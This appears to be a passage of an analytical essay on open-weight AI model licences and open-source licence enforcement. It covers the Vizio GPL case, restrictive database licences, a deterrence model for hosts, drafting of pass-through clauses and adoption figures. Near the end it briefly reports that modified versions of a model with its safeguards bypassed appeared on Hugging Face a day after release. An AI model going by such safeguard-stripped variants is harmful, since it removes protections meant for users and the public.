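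The Conservancy is now testing whether customers have such a right in California. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts six failed source-code submissions in the dispute. The Conservancy sued in October 2021 as a buyer rather than a copyright owner. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that buyers can enforce it as third-party beneficiaries because it was made for their benefit.

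Vizio replied that copyright law overrides any such contract claim and that the GPL has no third-party beneficiaries. In December 2023 the judge refused to end the case on those grounds, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy.

*When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises two further rulings. In December 2025 the judge held that GPLv2 does not oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software or to keep the device working afterwards. The Conservancy says it never claimed that devices had to keep working, and it still maintains that buyers are owed the installation scripts. In February 2026 the judge sent the main question of whether buyers can demand the source code to trial, because the evidence about the licence's intent and scope was in dispute. The trial will also cover the claim that Vizio made a direct promise when a menu on the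 television offered the code.

DLA Piper (2026) gave the trial date as 12 January 2026. But Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, recounts that the court postponed a key hearing about an hour before it was due to start, which also delayed the trial. The next trial date was 10 August. In early December 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". More than five years after it filed the case, the Conservancy still doesn't know whether it had the right to sue. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have trouble proving financial harm if it wins, although the court could order Vizio to supply the code.

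### "Good, not Evil"

In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford published software for JSON, a format for exchanging data, under the MIT licence with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." This is a very broad usage restriction, and Crockford is not known to have sued anyone over it.

The sentence mainly troubled software distributors. Debian and Fedora, which assemble collections of free software for Linux users, classed the licence as non-free. The programming language PHP included code under the licence, so Linux distributors replaced that code, and PHP itself later adopted a new JSON component. Google's code-hosting site rejected a project that contained the sentence. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, banned code under the licence from its releases and gave existing projects a few months to replace it.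 Crockford often told audiences that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exemption, and that IBM and its "minions" received permission to do evil. In 2022 the maintainers of the main Java version of the code put it in the public domain.

The restriction therefore changed what some distributors did, but it did not stop people with evil intentions from using the software. A distributor that wanted to obey could not tell what counted as evil or check the conduct of its thousands of users, so removing the software was safer.

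These distributors were also following a general rule. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in 1998 from Debian's guidelines, forbids licences from restricting the use of a program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative explains that it wanted commercial users to join the community and wanted to stop licences from excluding them.

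A practical argument also supports the rule. A Linux distribution contains thousands of programs. If each author could ban a few uses, anyone who installed the whole collection would have to obey every ban, including vague or contradictory ones. Under the Definition, a company's lawyers can approve a handful of standard licences and let programmers use anything that carries them.

Some programmers think this convenience doesn't justify permitting harmful uses. Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic Licence in 2019 to forbid uses that violate human rights, arguing that authors share responsibility for what others do with their work. The moral argument is serious, but a distributor that accepts the licence still has to interpret human-rights standards before it can ship a product.

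### Databases and cloud resale

Three database companies aimed their restrictions at a much smaller group. Each published its software openly, and cloud companies such as Amazon sold access to the software or to a compatible product. The database companies thought these sellers contributed too little in return.

MongoDB acted first and wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL). It requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run that service, including the tools for monitoring, backup and storage. The SSPL allows resale on that condition, but no large cloud company was likely to accept it. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and Redis each later let users choose between the SSPL and the company's own licence, which ruled out competing services.

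| Software | Earlier licence | Restricted from | What cloud companies did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | AGPL | October 2018 | Amazon launched a compatible database, DocumentDB; Alibaba Cloud made a deal with MongoDB | MongoDB kept the SSPL when the other two added an open-source option |
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 | Early 2021 | Amazon started its own version, OpenSearch | Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024 |
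| Redis | BSD, a permissive licence | March 2024 | Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a new version, Valkey | Redis added the AGPL as an option in May 2025 |

OpenSearch and Valkey are forks, independent versions that start from existing code. The new terms applied only to new releases, so Amazon could build on the last release under the old licence. Valkey appeared within about a week of Redis's announcement. A fork needs programmers to maintain it, and large cloud companies can afford them.

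The cloud companies seem to have taken the licences seriously, because they spent money on forks and substitutes when they could have kept selling the newest versions and waited for a lawsuit. In that sense the restrictions changed their conduct. The restrictions produced fewer paying customers than the database companies may have hoped, though Alibaba's agreement shows that some firms would rather pay. When Redis brought back an open-source licence, its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, wrote that the restriction had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. His admission about the community is more credible than his claim of success, which he had an incentive to make.

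The SSPL also led Debian, Fedora and Red Hat to drop MongoDB from their Linux distributions, and the Open Source Initiative does not accept the licence as open source.

### Why some conditions held

Because copyright clearly covered code, its owners could credibly threaten to sue, but only where they could prove which code was theirs. That was easier for BusyBox's developers, who could point to a recognisable program, than for Hellwig, whose contributions were scattered through a kernel that thousands of people had written.

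The defendants were also easy to find, because a television has its manufacturer's name on the box and a cloud company advertises its databases. FFmpeg, by contrast, would have had to pursue thousands of small app developers separately.

Compliance also depends on how burdensome it is. Keeping a licence file takes almost no effort, and most of the GitHub applications had one. An app developer who used MuPDF had to publish the whole app's code or buy a licence, but could expect to face no consequences for doing neither.

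Large companies have another reason to comply, which is that a future buyer may inspect their code and any problem found then could delay the sale. Even so, Black Duck's *2025 Open Source Risk in M&A by the Numbers* (2025) reports licence conflicts in 85% of the acquisitions it audited. Routine vetting probably helps too. In Black Duck's 2026 figures, 52% of codebases in aerospace, transport and related industries had conflicts, compared with 78% in data and AI. Black Duck attributes the lower rate to strict review of components in safety-critical work, although those codebases may also differ in size.

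An app store can apply stronger pressure than a buyer. Duan and colleagues examined past versions of 10,000 leading Android apps to see how developers handled security flaws in open-source libraries. Use of flawed versions of two libraries, OpenSSL and MoPub, kept rising until Google warned developers that it would block updates to their apps, and then fell quickly. Use of flawed versions of two other libraries, which Google had not warned about, kept rising. Google was enforcing security, not licences, but the developers were often small firms like those that had ignored the GPL, and they changed their code when the store threatened to block their updates.

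The acquirer and the app store could both find what they were looking for in the software itself, but breaching the ban on using Larch, the invented model, for harassment would leave no trace in the weights.

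## Judging whether each intermediary has a reason to honour the terms

NFT marketplaces stopped enforcing royalties to keep their traders, while most developers of permissively licensed GitHub applications included the licence text, which took almost no effort. Both outcomes depended on what the intermediary would lose by honouring the term and what it would lose by ignoring it. A model developer can estimate both losses before adding a restriction.

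### The comparison

The method comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from spending their time and resources on anything else. For a model licence, this means that an intermediary has a reason to honour a term when

*B* < *pL* + *R*

- *B* is the profit the intermediary gives up in a year by honouring the term, including the cost of any filters or staff it needs to comply.
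- *p* is the chance that somebody detects a breach that year and succeeds in penalising it.
- *L* is what the penalty would cost, including damages, legal fees and the loss of the right to use the model.
- *R* is the value of good relations with the developer that the intermediary expects to lose by breaking the term. If the developer might never find out, *R* is only a fraction of what the relationship is worth.

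The expected penalty is *pL*. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) treats a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as an expected punishment of $100. Repeated offences raise the chance of conviction. If each offence carries an independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A host that serves 50 forbidden customers, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, therefore has about a 40% chance of being exposed. A developer should estimate *p* for a whole year of breaches rather than for a single message.

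An NFT marketplace that ignored a creator's terms faced an expected penalty of zero, and good relations with the creator mattered only if the creator was as popular as Yuga Labs. The marketplace could lose much more business by honouring the terms, since Magic Eden lost up to a third of its market share within weeks. App makers who used MuPDF without publishing their code risked a copyright claim, but the chance of one was tiny.

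Amazon could not hide a breach of the database companies' terms, so it built substitutes. The inequality leaves out the option of using a substitute. Companies may still choose another model because of a restriction that nobody can profitably break, and Klyman notes that a client's cautious lawyers could recommend a model without restrictions.

### Ten hosts and one forbidden use

In this invented example, ten hosting companies run the same open model and each earns $1 million a year from it. The licence forbids one use that brings in 5% of that income, or $50,000 per host. To keep the arithmetic simple, all income counts as profit and the developer has nothing else to offer the hosts, so *R* is zero.

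Each host that complies with the term makes it more profitable for the others to break it. If all ten hosts allow the prohibited use, a host that decides to refuse it gives up $50,000. With a 1% chance of a penalty, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make refusing worthwhile. If the other nine hosts refuse, the tenth could take their customers and earn the full $500,000, so the penalty must exceed $50 million.

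A company this small could not pay $50 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with few assets treats any liability larger than those assets as if it equalled them. If the tenth host has $2 million in assets, a 1% chance of losing everything costs it $20,000 on average, however high the damages in the licence. Refusing $500,000 would make financial sense only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 25%.

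Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of punishment does. Shavell's limit gives one reason to expect this of small hosts. Once a penalty exceeds what a host owns, raising it further doesn't deter the host more, but raising the chance of having to pay still does.

The next table varies the example. In the last two rows, the host expects to earn $1.2 million from access to the developer's next model. The developer withdraws that access if it discovers the breach, and the probability of discovery is the same as the probability of the penalty.

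| Situation | Business the host would give up | Chance of a penalty | Expected loss from damaged relations | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hosts allow the use | $50,000 | 1% | $0 | $5 million |
| Nine of ten refuse | $500,000 | 1% | $0 | $50 million |
| Only two hosts exist, and one refuses | $100,000 | 1% | $0 | $10 million |
| Nine refuse, and a breach is easy to see | $500,000 | 50% | $0 | $1 million |
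| Nine refuse, and the tenth needs the next model | $500,000 | 1% | $12,000 | $48.8 million |
| Nine refuse, the tenth needs the next model, and a breach is easy to see | $500,000 | 50% | $600,000 | No penalty needed |

The two hosts in the third row still earn $1 million each. If they split the original $10 million market instead, the one that allowed the use would again have $500,000 at stake. But each would be five times as large and probably have more to lose, and the developer would have only two companies to watch.

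Wanting access to the next model gives a host little reason to honour the terms when the developer is unlikely to notice a breach. It also gives the developer no leverage if the next model's weights will be open to everyone, including hosts that broke the last licence. The developer then needs something else to withhold, such as early access, engineering help or permission to host a closed model. Even then, a host can keep selling access to the models it already has. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that older Qwen and DeepSeek models still attracted requests after newer versions came out.

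Real models can have more than ten hosts. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws mainly on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that can send a customer's request to the cheapest or fastest host. The number of hosting companies rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some models had more than 20 hosts. In late 2025, Li and colleagues counted 29 hosts on another service, AI Ping, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

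The example probably overstates how much business the tenth host would gain. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host raises its price for a model by 1%, use on that host falls by only slightly more than 1% in the short run, so some customers stay even when a rival sells the same model for less. Refused customers have more reason to move, because they no longer have a service. But if the tenth host attracted only half of the forbidden business that the other nine turned away, it would have $275,000 at stake, and the penalty would need to exceed $27.5 million. Competition also pushes down prices, so hosts keep only part of their income as profit. At a 20% profit margin, the original $50 million would fall to $10 million.

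A developer might try to make up for a low chance of detection by demanding higher damages. Legal scholars often recommend this approach. If the chance of punishment is 25%, for example, the penalty would be four times the harm. Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that multiplying damages this way is almost never necessary, because other remedies, often smaller ones, can deter just as well.

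Shavell's analysis suggests that a limited penalty can achieve more if it excuses anyone who takes a specified precaution. For example, a licence might make a host with $2 million in assets liable for any harassment by its customers. If a filter that costs $150,000 a year cut the host's chance of losing everything from 10% to 5%, it would save the host $100,000 on average and wouldn't be worth buying. If the licence instead excused any host that ran the filter, buying it would remove the whole 10% risk and save $200,000 on average.

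### How model terms differ from royalties

The tenth host resembles Blur, which attracted NFT traders by charging less than its rivals. The analogy fits some model restrictions much better than others.

In Huber and Schlosberg's analysis, every buyer who wants to keep an NFT has a reason to avoid the royalty charged on each sale, because avoiding it leaves the buyer better off by that amount. By contrast, a customer who uses a model to summarise invoices loses nothing under a harassment ban, and a host loses no income by putting the ban in that customer's contract. Klyman points out that most users have no interest in generating prohibited content. A licence fee for large companies, like the one for Larch, is closer to a royalty, because any company that owes it saves money by not paying.

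The size of the forbidden demand depends on which use is banned. More than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses in Klyman's review concern potentially illegal content, such as scams and malware. Many hosts would probably turn such customers away anyway, so *B* is close to zero for them. These hosts comply, but the restriction still fails the test of conduct because it doesn't change what they do.

Honouring a ban on sexual content can cost an intermediary much more. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed over 100 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) on OpenRouter, describes the "outsized popularity" of creative role-play. Not all role-play is sexual, and developers' bans differ. Klyman found that DeepSeek broadly prohibited some types of sexual content, while Meta prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence.

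Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, report that people seeking to create and view pornography account for a substantial share of traffic on Civitai, a hub for image-generation models. Their evidence is partly informal, including a Reddit user's count of popular tags, but it suggests that a strict ban could drive away many visitors. Civitai nevertheless tightened its rules in 2023 after users criticised its lack of moderation. Gorwa and Veale think it may also have wanted to improve its reputation while seeking investment. Losing an investor can be as damaging as a fine, so the estimate of *L* should include pressure from people other than the developer.

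A model's developer usually can't see a breach of the terms, whereas anyone could look for unpaid royalties on the blockchain. But the developer may have a legal claim over the breach, while creators had no legal claim to the royalties.

Someone with downloaded weights and a suitable computer can also run a model without any intermediary, whereas even a private NFT sale required two people to trust each other. After Civitai tightened its rules, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case the site removed them. Civitai had no control over those copies. Hosts matter more for models as large as Kimi K3, because few people have the hardware to run them.

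### Who complies out of legal caution

Klyman expects companies to comply because their lawyers dislike risk. A cautious company treats the expected penalty as larger than *p* times *L*. A bank that could make $50,000 from a forbidden use is unlikely to pay lawyers to find out whether copyright protects weights. It also has plenty of assets for a court to seize, so Shavell's limit hardly affects it.

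This argument is persuasive about companies with legal departments, and the cloud companies' response to restrictive database licences supports it. But Klyman presents it as an expectation and gives no data on compliance. Companies may also become less cautious if courts reject developers' copyright claims over weights.

Legal caution also better explains how a company uses a model itself than how it polices its customers. A host can easily avoid harassing people itself, but stopping its customers from doing so costs money, which may be why Klyman saw little sign of hosts doing it.

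The argument doesn't cover individuals who run models at home, small or anonymous firms with little to lose, or firms whose whole business is the forbidden use, such as websites that make nude images of people without their consent. A company that received the model under the wrong licence can't be cautious about terms it has never seen. Klyman observes that a ban also does little to help a vulnerable person who asks a model for self-harm content.

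Klyman suggests that open developers may lose little by adding another prohibition, because they often can't enforce their policies against individuals. Open developers in the review banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a developer will act on a breach. Stigler notes a similar problem with employment contracts, where promises to be creative or noble are so hard to enforce that people either leave them out or act only on flagrant violations.

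### A checklist for a proposed restriction

Answer these questions separately for each hub, fine-tuner, host and application maker:

1. How much profit would it give up in a year, including the cost of compliance? Estimate this once on the assumption that all its rivals break the term, and again on the assumption that they all honour it.
2. How many rivals offer the same model, and how easily could a refused customer switch to them?
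3. Who would notice a breach, and could that person do anything about it?
4. How large a penalty could the intermediary pay?
5. What does it want from the developer that the public release doesn't already provide?
6. Could it switch to a similar model without the restriction?
7. Would it refuse the forbidden use even if the licence allowed it?
8. How many of the people who want the forbidden use could run the model themselves?

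## Choosing and writing the restriction

After estimating what each intermediary would lose by honouring a term, a developer must choose which document to put the term in and how to word it. Most licensed models carry an open-source licence, which cannot restrict use. Developers who want more control can publish a usage policy alongside such a licence, adopt a behavioural-use licence, write their own terms or forbid commercial use. Since early 2025, developers have moved both towards and away from permissive licences. DeepSeek and Google adopted them for major models, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Amazon limited some or all commercial use.

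### Five ways to license a model

A permissive licence alone gives the developer no control over how people use the model, but its terms are already familiar to recipients' lawyers. It can also reduce the developer's paperwork in Europe. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them, but generally exempts models under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer of a smaller model could therefore lose the exemption by adding a usage restriction.

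Some developers keep the permissive licence and publish a policy or guidance beside it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which come with advice to obey the law and take care in high-risk uses. Because Microsoft presents this as guidance, it doesn't contradict the licence. Chae and colleagues think a usage policy can shape what a community accepts even where nobody can sue over it, but they list the effect on misuse as an open question.

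A behavioural-use licence lists forbidden uses in its terms, and using an existing one saves a small team from drafting its own. For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) interviewed four researchers and developers who had released projects under such licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have needed resources the team didn't have.

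The same research group hosts a free licence generator. A developer chooses open, research-only or proprietary use, then says whether the licence covers a model, source code or an application. The generator inserts ten mandatory restrictions and offers fifteen optional ones. As of 2025, no court had tested such clauses.

Large companies more often write a custom community licence, which can combine a list of forbidden uses with commercial limits and any other terms the company wants. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, denies people who live in the European Union and companies based there the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle more than one type of data. They may still use products that others build on those models. No standard licence has a clause like this, so every company that considers the model has to pay someone to read the terms.

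A non-commercial licence lets researchers study the model while the developer keeps the chance to sell commercial rights. Meta released the first Llama this way in February 2023, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. The Canadian company Cohere uses a Creative Commons non-commercial licence with an acceptable-use addendum. This option reduces adoption most when the model is very large, because the companies that could run it for other people are commercial.

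### How a pass-through clause works

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, contain a detailed pass-through clause. The forbidden uses are on a separate web page, the Prohibited Use Policy, "which is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* uses the same words for its own policy. This wording makes a breach of the policy a breach of the licence. If a Gemma user breaches the policy, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives.

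Suppose that Larch, the invented model, came with terms like Gemma's. The programmer who fine-tuned it and wanted to upload Larch-Support would have to do the following:

1. Include the harassment ban "as an enforceable provision" in whatever licence covers Larch-Support, and tell recipients that the ban applies to them.
2. Give every recipient a copy of the original Larch terms.
3. Mark the files that the programmer has changed.
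4. Add a text file stating that Larch is subject to those terms and where to find them.

The programmer could add further terms, but only if they didn't conflict with the agreement. Relabelling the model as MIT-licensed would break the agreement, because the MIT license allows any use.

The host's position depends on how the licence defines distribution. Many software licences apply their conditions only when someone hands over a copy, and a hosting company never does. Google covers hosts by counting access through an API or a website as distribution. A host of Larch-Support would have every duty on the list except providing the text file, and would need to put the harassment ban in its customers' contracts. The application maker also offers the model's functions over the web, so the ban should appear in the terms that shoppers accept.

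Google's definition of a derivative is equally broad. It includes a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, even if that model contains none of Gemma's weights. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, so a company can publish an article it generated with Gemma without attaching the terms.

A recipient can still leave the restriction out when passing the weights on. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaks the agreement. It can do this on its own servers, but the clause gives it no technical means of reaching a copy on someone else's computer.

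### Where the drafting goes wrong

Neither Qwen's licence nor its model card mentions Alibaba's usage policy, so the policy doesn't travel with the weights. According to Chae and colleagues, the policy covers high-risk uses, platform abuse and the protection of minors, with penalties such as warnings and removal. These penalties suit an online service whose customers have accounts, but Alibaba has no account to warn or remove when someone downloads Qwen from a hub and runs it at home.

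Linking to the policy on the model card would tell people about the policy, but it would still conflict with Apache 2.0, the licence on most Qwen models. Apache grants everyone a broad right to use, copy and modify the work, and none of its conditions for redistribution concerns the purpose of the use. Someone accused of breaking the policy could reply that the licence had already permitted what they did. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides such a policy.

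The developer can avoid this conflict by moving the restriction into the licence and giving the licence a new name. Chae and colleagues drafted a revision of Apache 2.0 that attaches the usage policy as an exhibit and states whether people may train other models on the outputs. Keeping a familiar name for altered terms would mislead people who read only the name. In *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, RedMonk objects that the "Modified MIT" licence on some Kimi and Mistral models is neither MIT nor open source. Moonshot dropped that name when it wrote the licence for Kimi K3.

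Even an accurate licence label may omit some of the terms that apply to a model. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training smaller models from other developers on the output of a larger one. Chae and colleagues note that both the MIT licence and the original base model's terms apply to these distilled models. Someone who reads only the "MIT" label could miss a restriction that DeepSeek had no power to remove.

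Developers also word the same prohibition differently. McDuff and colleagues compared harassment clauses in 2025:

| Terms | Wording |
|---|---|
| BigScience's RAIL licence | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" |
| Llama 2 and 3 | Taking part in or encouraging "the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of any person or group |
| Gemma | "Facilitating methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others" |

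A newspaper might use each model to sharpen an editorial that calls a minister incompetent. The editorial disparages the minister, so it may break the RAIL clause, although a lawyer could argue that "otherwise harass" limits the clause to disparagement that amounts to harassment. Llama's clause doesn't mention disparagement. The editorial may be an insult under Gemma's clause, but the newspaper would probably deny that it was bullying anyone. A company that uses all three models would have to follow the strictest reading or keep track of which model it used for each job.

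Larch's developer could ban something narrower, such as using the model to threaten people or to keep messaging someone who has asked for the messages to stop. A company could turn that into a filter or a rule for its staff. This wording would miss other abuse, such as hundreds of people each sending one insult. I would still choose it if the aim is to change what companies do, because a cautious company can't comply with a rule it doesn't understand.

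Meta's Llama 4 policy has the opposite problem. It prohibits failing to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of an AI system, but doesn't say what kind of disclosure would be enough. Amazon was more specific in the terms for Ergo, an open-weight coding model released on 1 December 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that anyone who uses Ergo for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, testing and notices to end users. A company can show that it took these precautions, though it may still argue about how much testing is enough.

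The same number can mean different things in different commercial thresholds, even though such thresholds look more precise. The license for Mistral's coding model Devstral 2 gives no rights to anyone whose company or employer had more than $20 million in worldwide revenue in the preceding month (Willison, 2026). Kimi K2.5 also has a monthly threshold of $20 million, but it counts the revenue of the product that uses the model, and exceeding it only requires displaying the model's name. Ergo's threshold is $20 million over twelve months, counted across the whole corporate group, and it applies only to companies that host the model for others.

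A firm with revenue of $5 million a month can therefore use Devstral 2 freely and build a product on Kimi K2.5 without displaying the model's name. But its revenue is $60 million a year, so it needs a separate contract before it can host Ergo, even if Ergo would bring in only a few thousand dollars.

The date of measurement also matters. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a licence for Llama 4, but it counts users in the month before the model's release. A company that passes 700 million a year later needs no permission for that version.

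Keeping the policy and the licence in one file also helps. Google's and Meta's terms point to policies on their websites, so someone with only the downloaded files may not have the list of forbidden uses. Google's terms also don't cover what happens to existing users if the policy changes. Amazon put its usage policy in the same document as the Ergo licence, which must accompany every copy.

KIberblick found no rule in Amazon's terms for Ergo on whether people may train other models on its outputs, and no choice of governing law or court. By contrast, Llama 2's licence prohibited using the model to improve other large language models, as Fortune (2023) reported. Google's Gemma terms specify California law and the courts of Santa Clara County.

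### How many developers attach restrictions

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues (2024) found RAIL licences on 1% of licensed Hugging Face repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Text-to-image models adopted them most often. McDuff and colleagues connect this to the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion under a RAIL licence, so part of the growth may reflect one popular model and its derivatives rather than thousands of separate decisions to restrict use.

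The figures below use different denominators and categories.

| Source and date of data | Models counted | With behavioural restrictions | With permissive or open-source licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, January 2024 | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0% under RAIL | 38.1% Apache and 17.5% MIT |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Almost 650,000 licensed models, out of 1.7 million | 12.1% | 61.5% |
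| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | The 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2% with an acceptable-use policy | 61.4% |
| RedMonk, 2026 | Almost 1 million licensed models, out of about 2.9 million | No combined figure | More than two thirds |

The number of models under behavioural restrictions rose from 41,700 to roughly 78,000, and McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that adoption was growing. But the total number of licensed models grew much faster, so the share under these restrictions fell by half. The real fall may be a little larger, because the 2025 paper uses "RAIL" for all licences with behavioural restrictions, whereas the 2024 paper counted Llama 2's licence separately. Of all models on Hugging Face in 2025, including unlicensed ones, about 5% had a licence with behavioural restrictions.

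Chae and colleagues found an acceptable-use policy on 106 of the 500 popular models they studied, or 21.2%. This is not a sign of recovery, because a few large companies account for many of the most popular models. Seventeen of the 106 were Gemma models. They also left out Qwen's usage policy. Qwen supplied another 96 of the 500 models, so including its policy would raise the figure to 40.4% without changing the restrictions that anyone received with those models.

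McDuff and colleagues counted 308 licences made with the licence generator in 14 months, after removing obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. Research-only licences were the most common, and about half of the developers customised the clauses. This shows that some people want tailored restrictions, but 308 is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of licensed models on Hugging Face, and a person can generate a licence without releasing anything under it.

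### Whether competition removes restrictions

NFT marketplaces stopped collecting royalties that benefited somebody else, whereas a model developer can drop restrictions it set itself. It has a reason to do so if recipients can get an equally good model without them. A ban on using the model for harassment brings the developer no revenue and can drive cautious companies to other models, though it may protect the developer's reputation.

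The history of the main model families is mixed:

| Family | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Research only in February 2023 | Commercial use from July 2023, with a usage policy and a 700-million-user limit |
| DeepSeek | Behavioural restrictions on early models, including V3 | MIT for R1 |
| Qwen | A 100-million-user limit on Qwen-VL | Apache 2.0 for the models released in July 2025 |
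| Gemma | Google's own terms from 2024 | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in April 2026 |
| Stable Diffusion | A behavioural-use licence | An open-source licence, then a behavioural-use licence again |
| Kimi | MIT with a duty to display the name | A custom licence for K3, which requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement |

GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was already under the MIT license in July 2025. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 that August.

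Google's decision to drop its restrictive terms for new Gemma releases is the best evidence that competition matters. In April 2025 Willison called Llama's licence a growing liability because Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral offered real alternatives. Gemma still had its own restrictive terms then, but a year later Google switched to Apache 2.0 for new releases. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers wanted clarity and should be able to build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that Google had acknowledged developers' frustration with AI licensing.

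But the restrictions in Gemma's earlier terms did not prevent wide use. By the time Gemma 4 came out, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google may have expected even wider use under Apache.

DeepSeek's reasons are harder to establish. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers who switch between restrictive and open licences are struggling with clauses that have no standard form and haven't been tested in court. Chae and colleagues, writing later, still describe DeepSeek's restrictive agreement as the licence for its non-distilled models. That description fits V3 but not R1, so the terms need checking for each model.

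Restrictions on training data can also limit the choice of licence for a model. The Allen Institute for AI first released its Dolma dataset under a licence with behavioural restrictions. It then switched Dolma to an open licence, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

Some recipients prefer restrictions. PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, favours very open models with licences that forbid unethical uses. Developers don't always move towards fewer obligations either. Stable Diffusion, for example, returned to a behavioural-use licence.

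Other companies have recently added commercial limits. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, bans commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, though it calls the licence "MIT-style", according to Old Zhang's AI Learning in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*. Mistral restricted Devstral 2 in December 2025 but released the smaller version under Apache 2.0. This split makes commercial sense if large companies would pay for the bigger model and the free one helps attract users.

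The blog Interconnected similarly attributes Kimi K3's terms to the expense of training such a model and Moonshot's preparations to become a public company. Businesses can generally use K3 internally without paying, but Moonshot may get a share of the revenue when large hosts sell access to it. Unlike a harassment ban, this kind of term can bring in revenue that partly makes up for the users it drives away.

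The best models can probably carry more restrictions because recipients have fewer substitutes. Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, ahead of Ergo at 74.2% and GLM 5.3 at 69.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo each have their own licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists its licence as "kimi-k3.1-pro". Two models are weak evidence, and Ergo came out too recently to show whether its terms will deter anyone.

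Amazon sells access to Ergo through its own cloud service, Bedrock, so it has an interest in limiting other hosts. MongoDB and Elastic earlier used the same kind of limit against Amazon.

Ergo's terms also show that a licence can combine behavioural restrictions with commercial ones. Once Amazon had decided to write a custom licence, adding a list of forbidden uses had little downside for Amazon, since companies would have to read the document anyway. One of the rules forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. By 2 December, the day after the release, KIberblick had found modified versions on Hugging Face that did this.

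According to Old Zhang's AI Learning, Alibaba has published no weights for Qwen 3.6-Plus and offers the model only through an API, rather than releasing it under a stricter licence.

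## Making the restriction bind people who never agreed to it

A developer can bind people who never agreed to a usage restriction if it owns a right that they must respect anyway. Copyright gives open-source programmers such a right over their code. Developers of open-weight models may not have one, because a training process rather than a person sets the numbers in the weights. In 2026, Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights. Without copyright, a developer has only its contracts, and Henderson and Lemley argue that federal law may override parts of those.

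### Copyright conditions and contractual promises

A copyright licence is permission to copy, and the owner can attach conditions to it. Someone who copies the work while breaking a condition has no permission, so the owner can sue them for infringement even if the two have no contract.

In the open-source case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published free software for programming the chips in model locomotives. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required. Katzer argued that this was at most a broken promise. In 2008 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, which made those terms conditions, and copying without meeting them could infringe copyright. So Jacobsen did not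 have to show that Katzer had signed or clicked anything.

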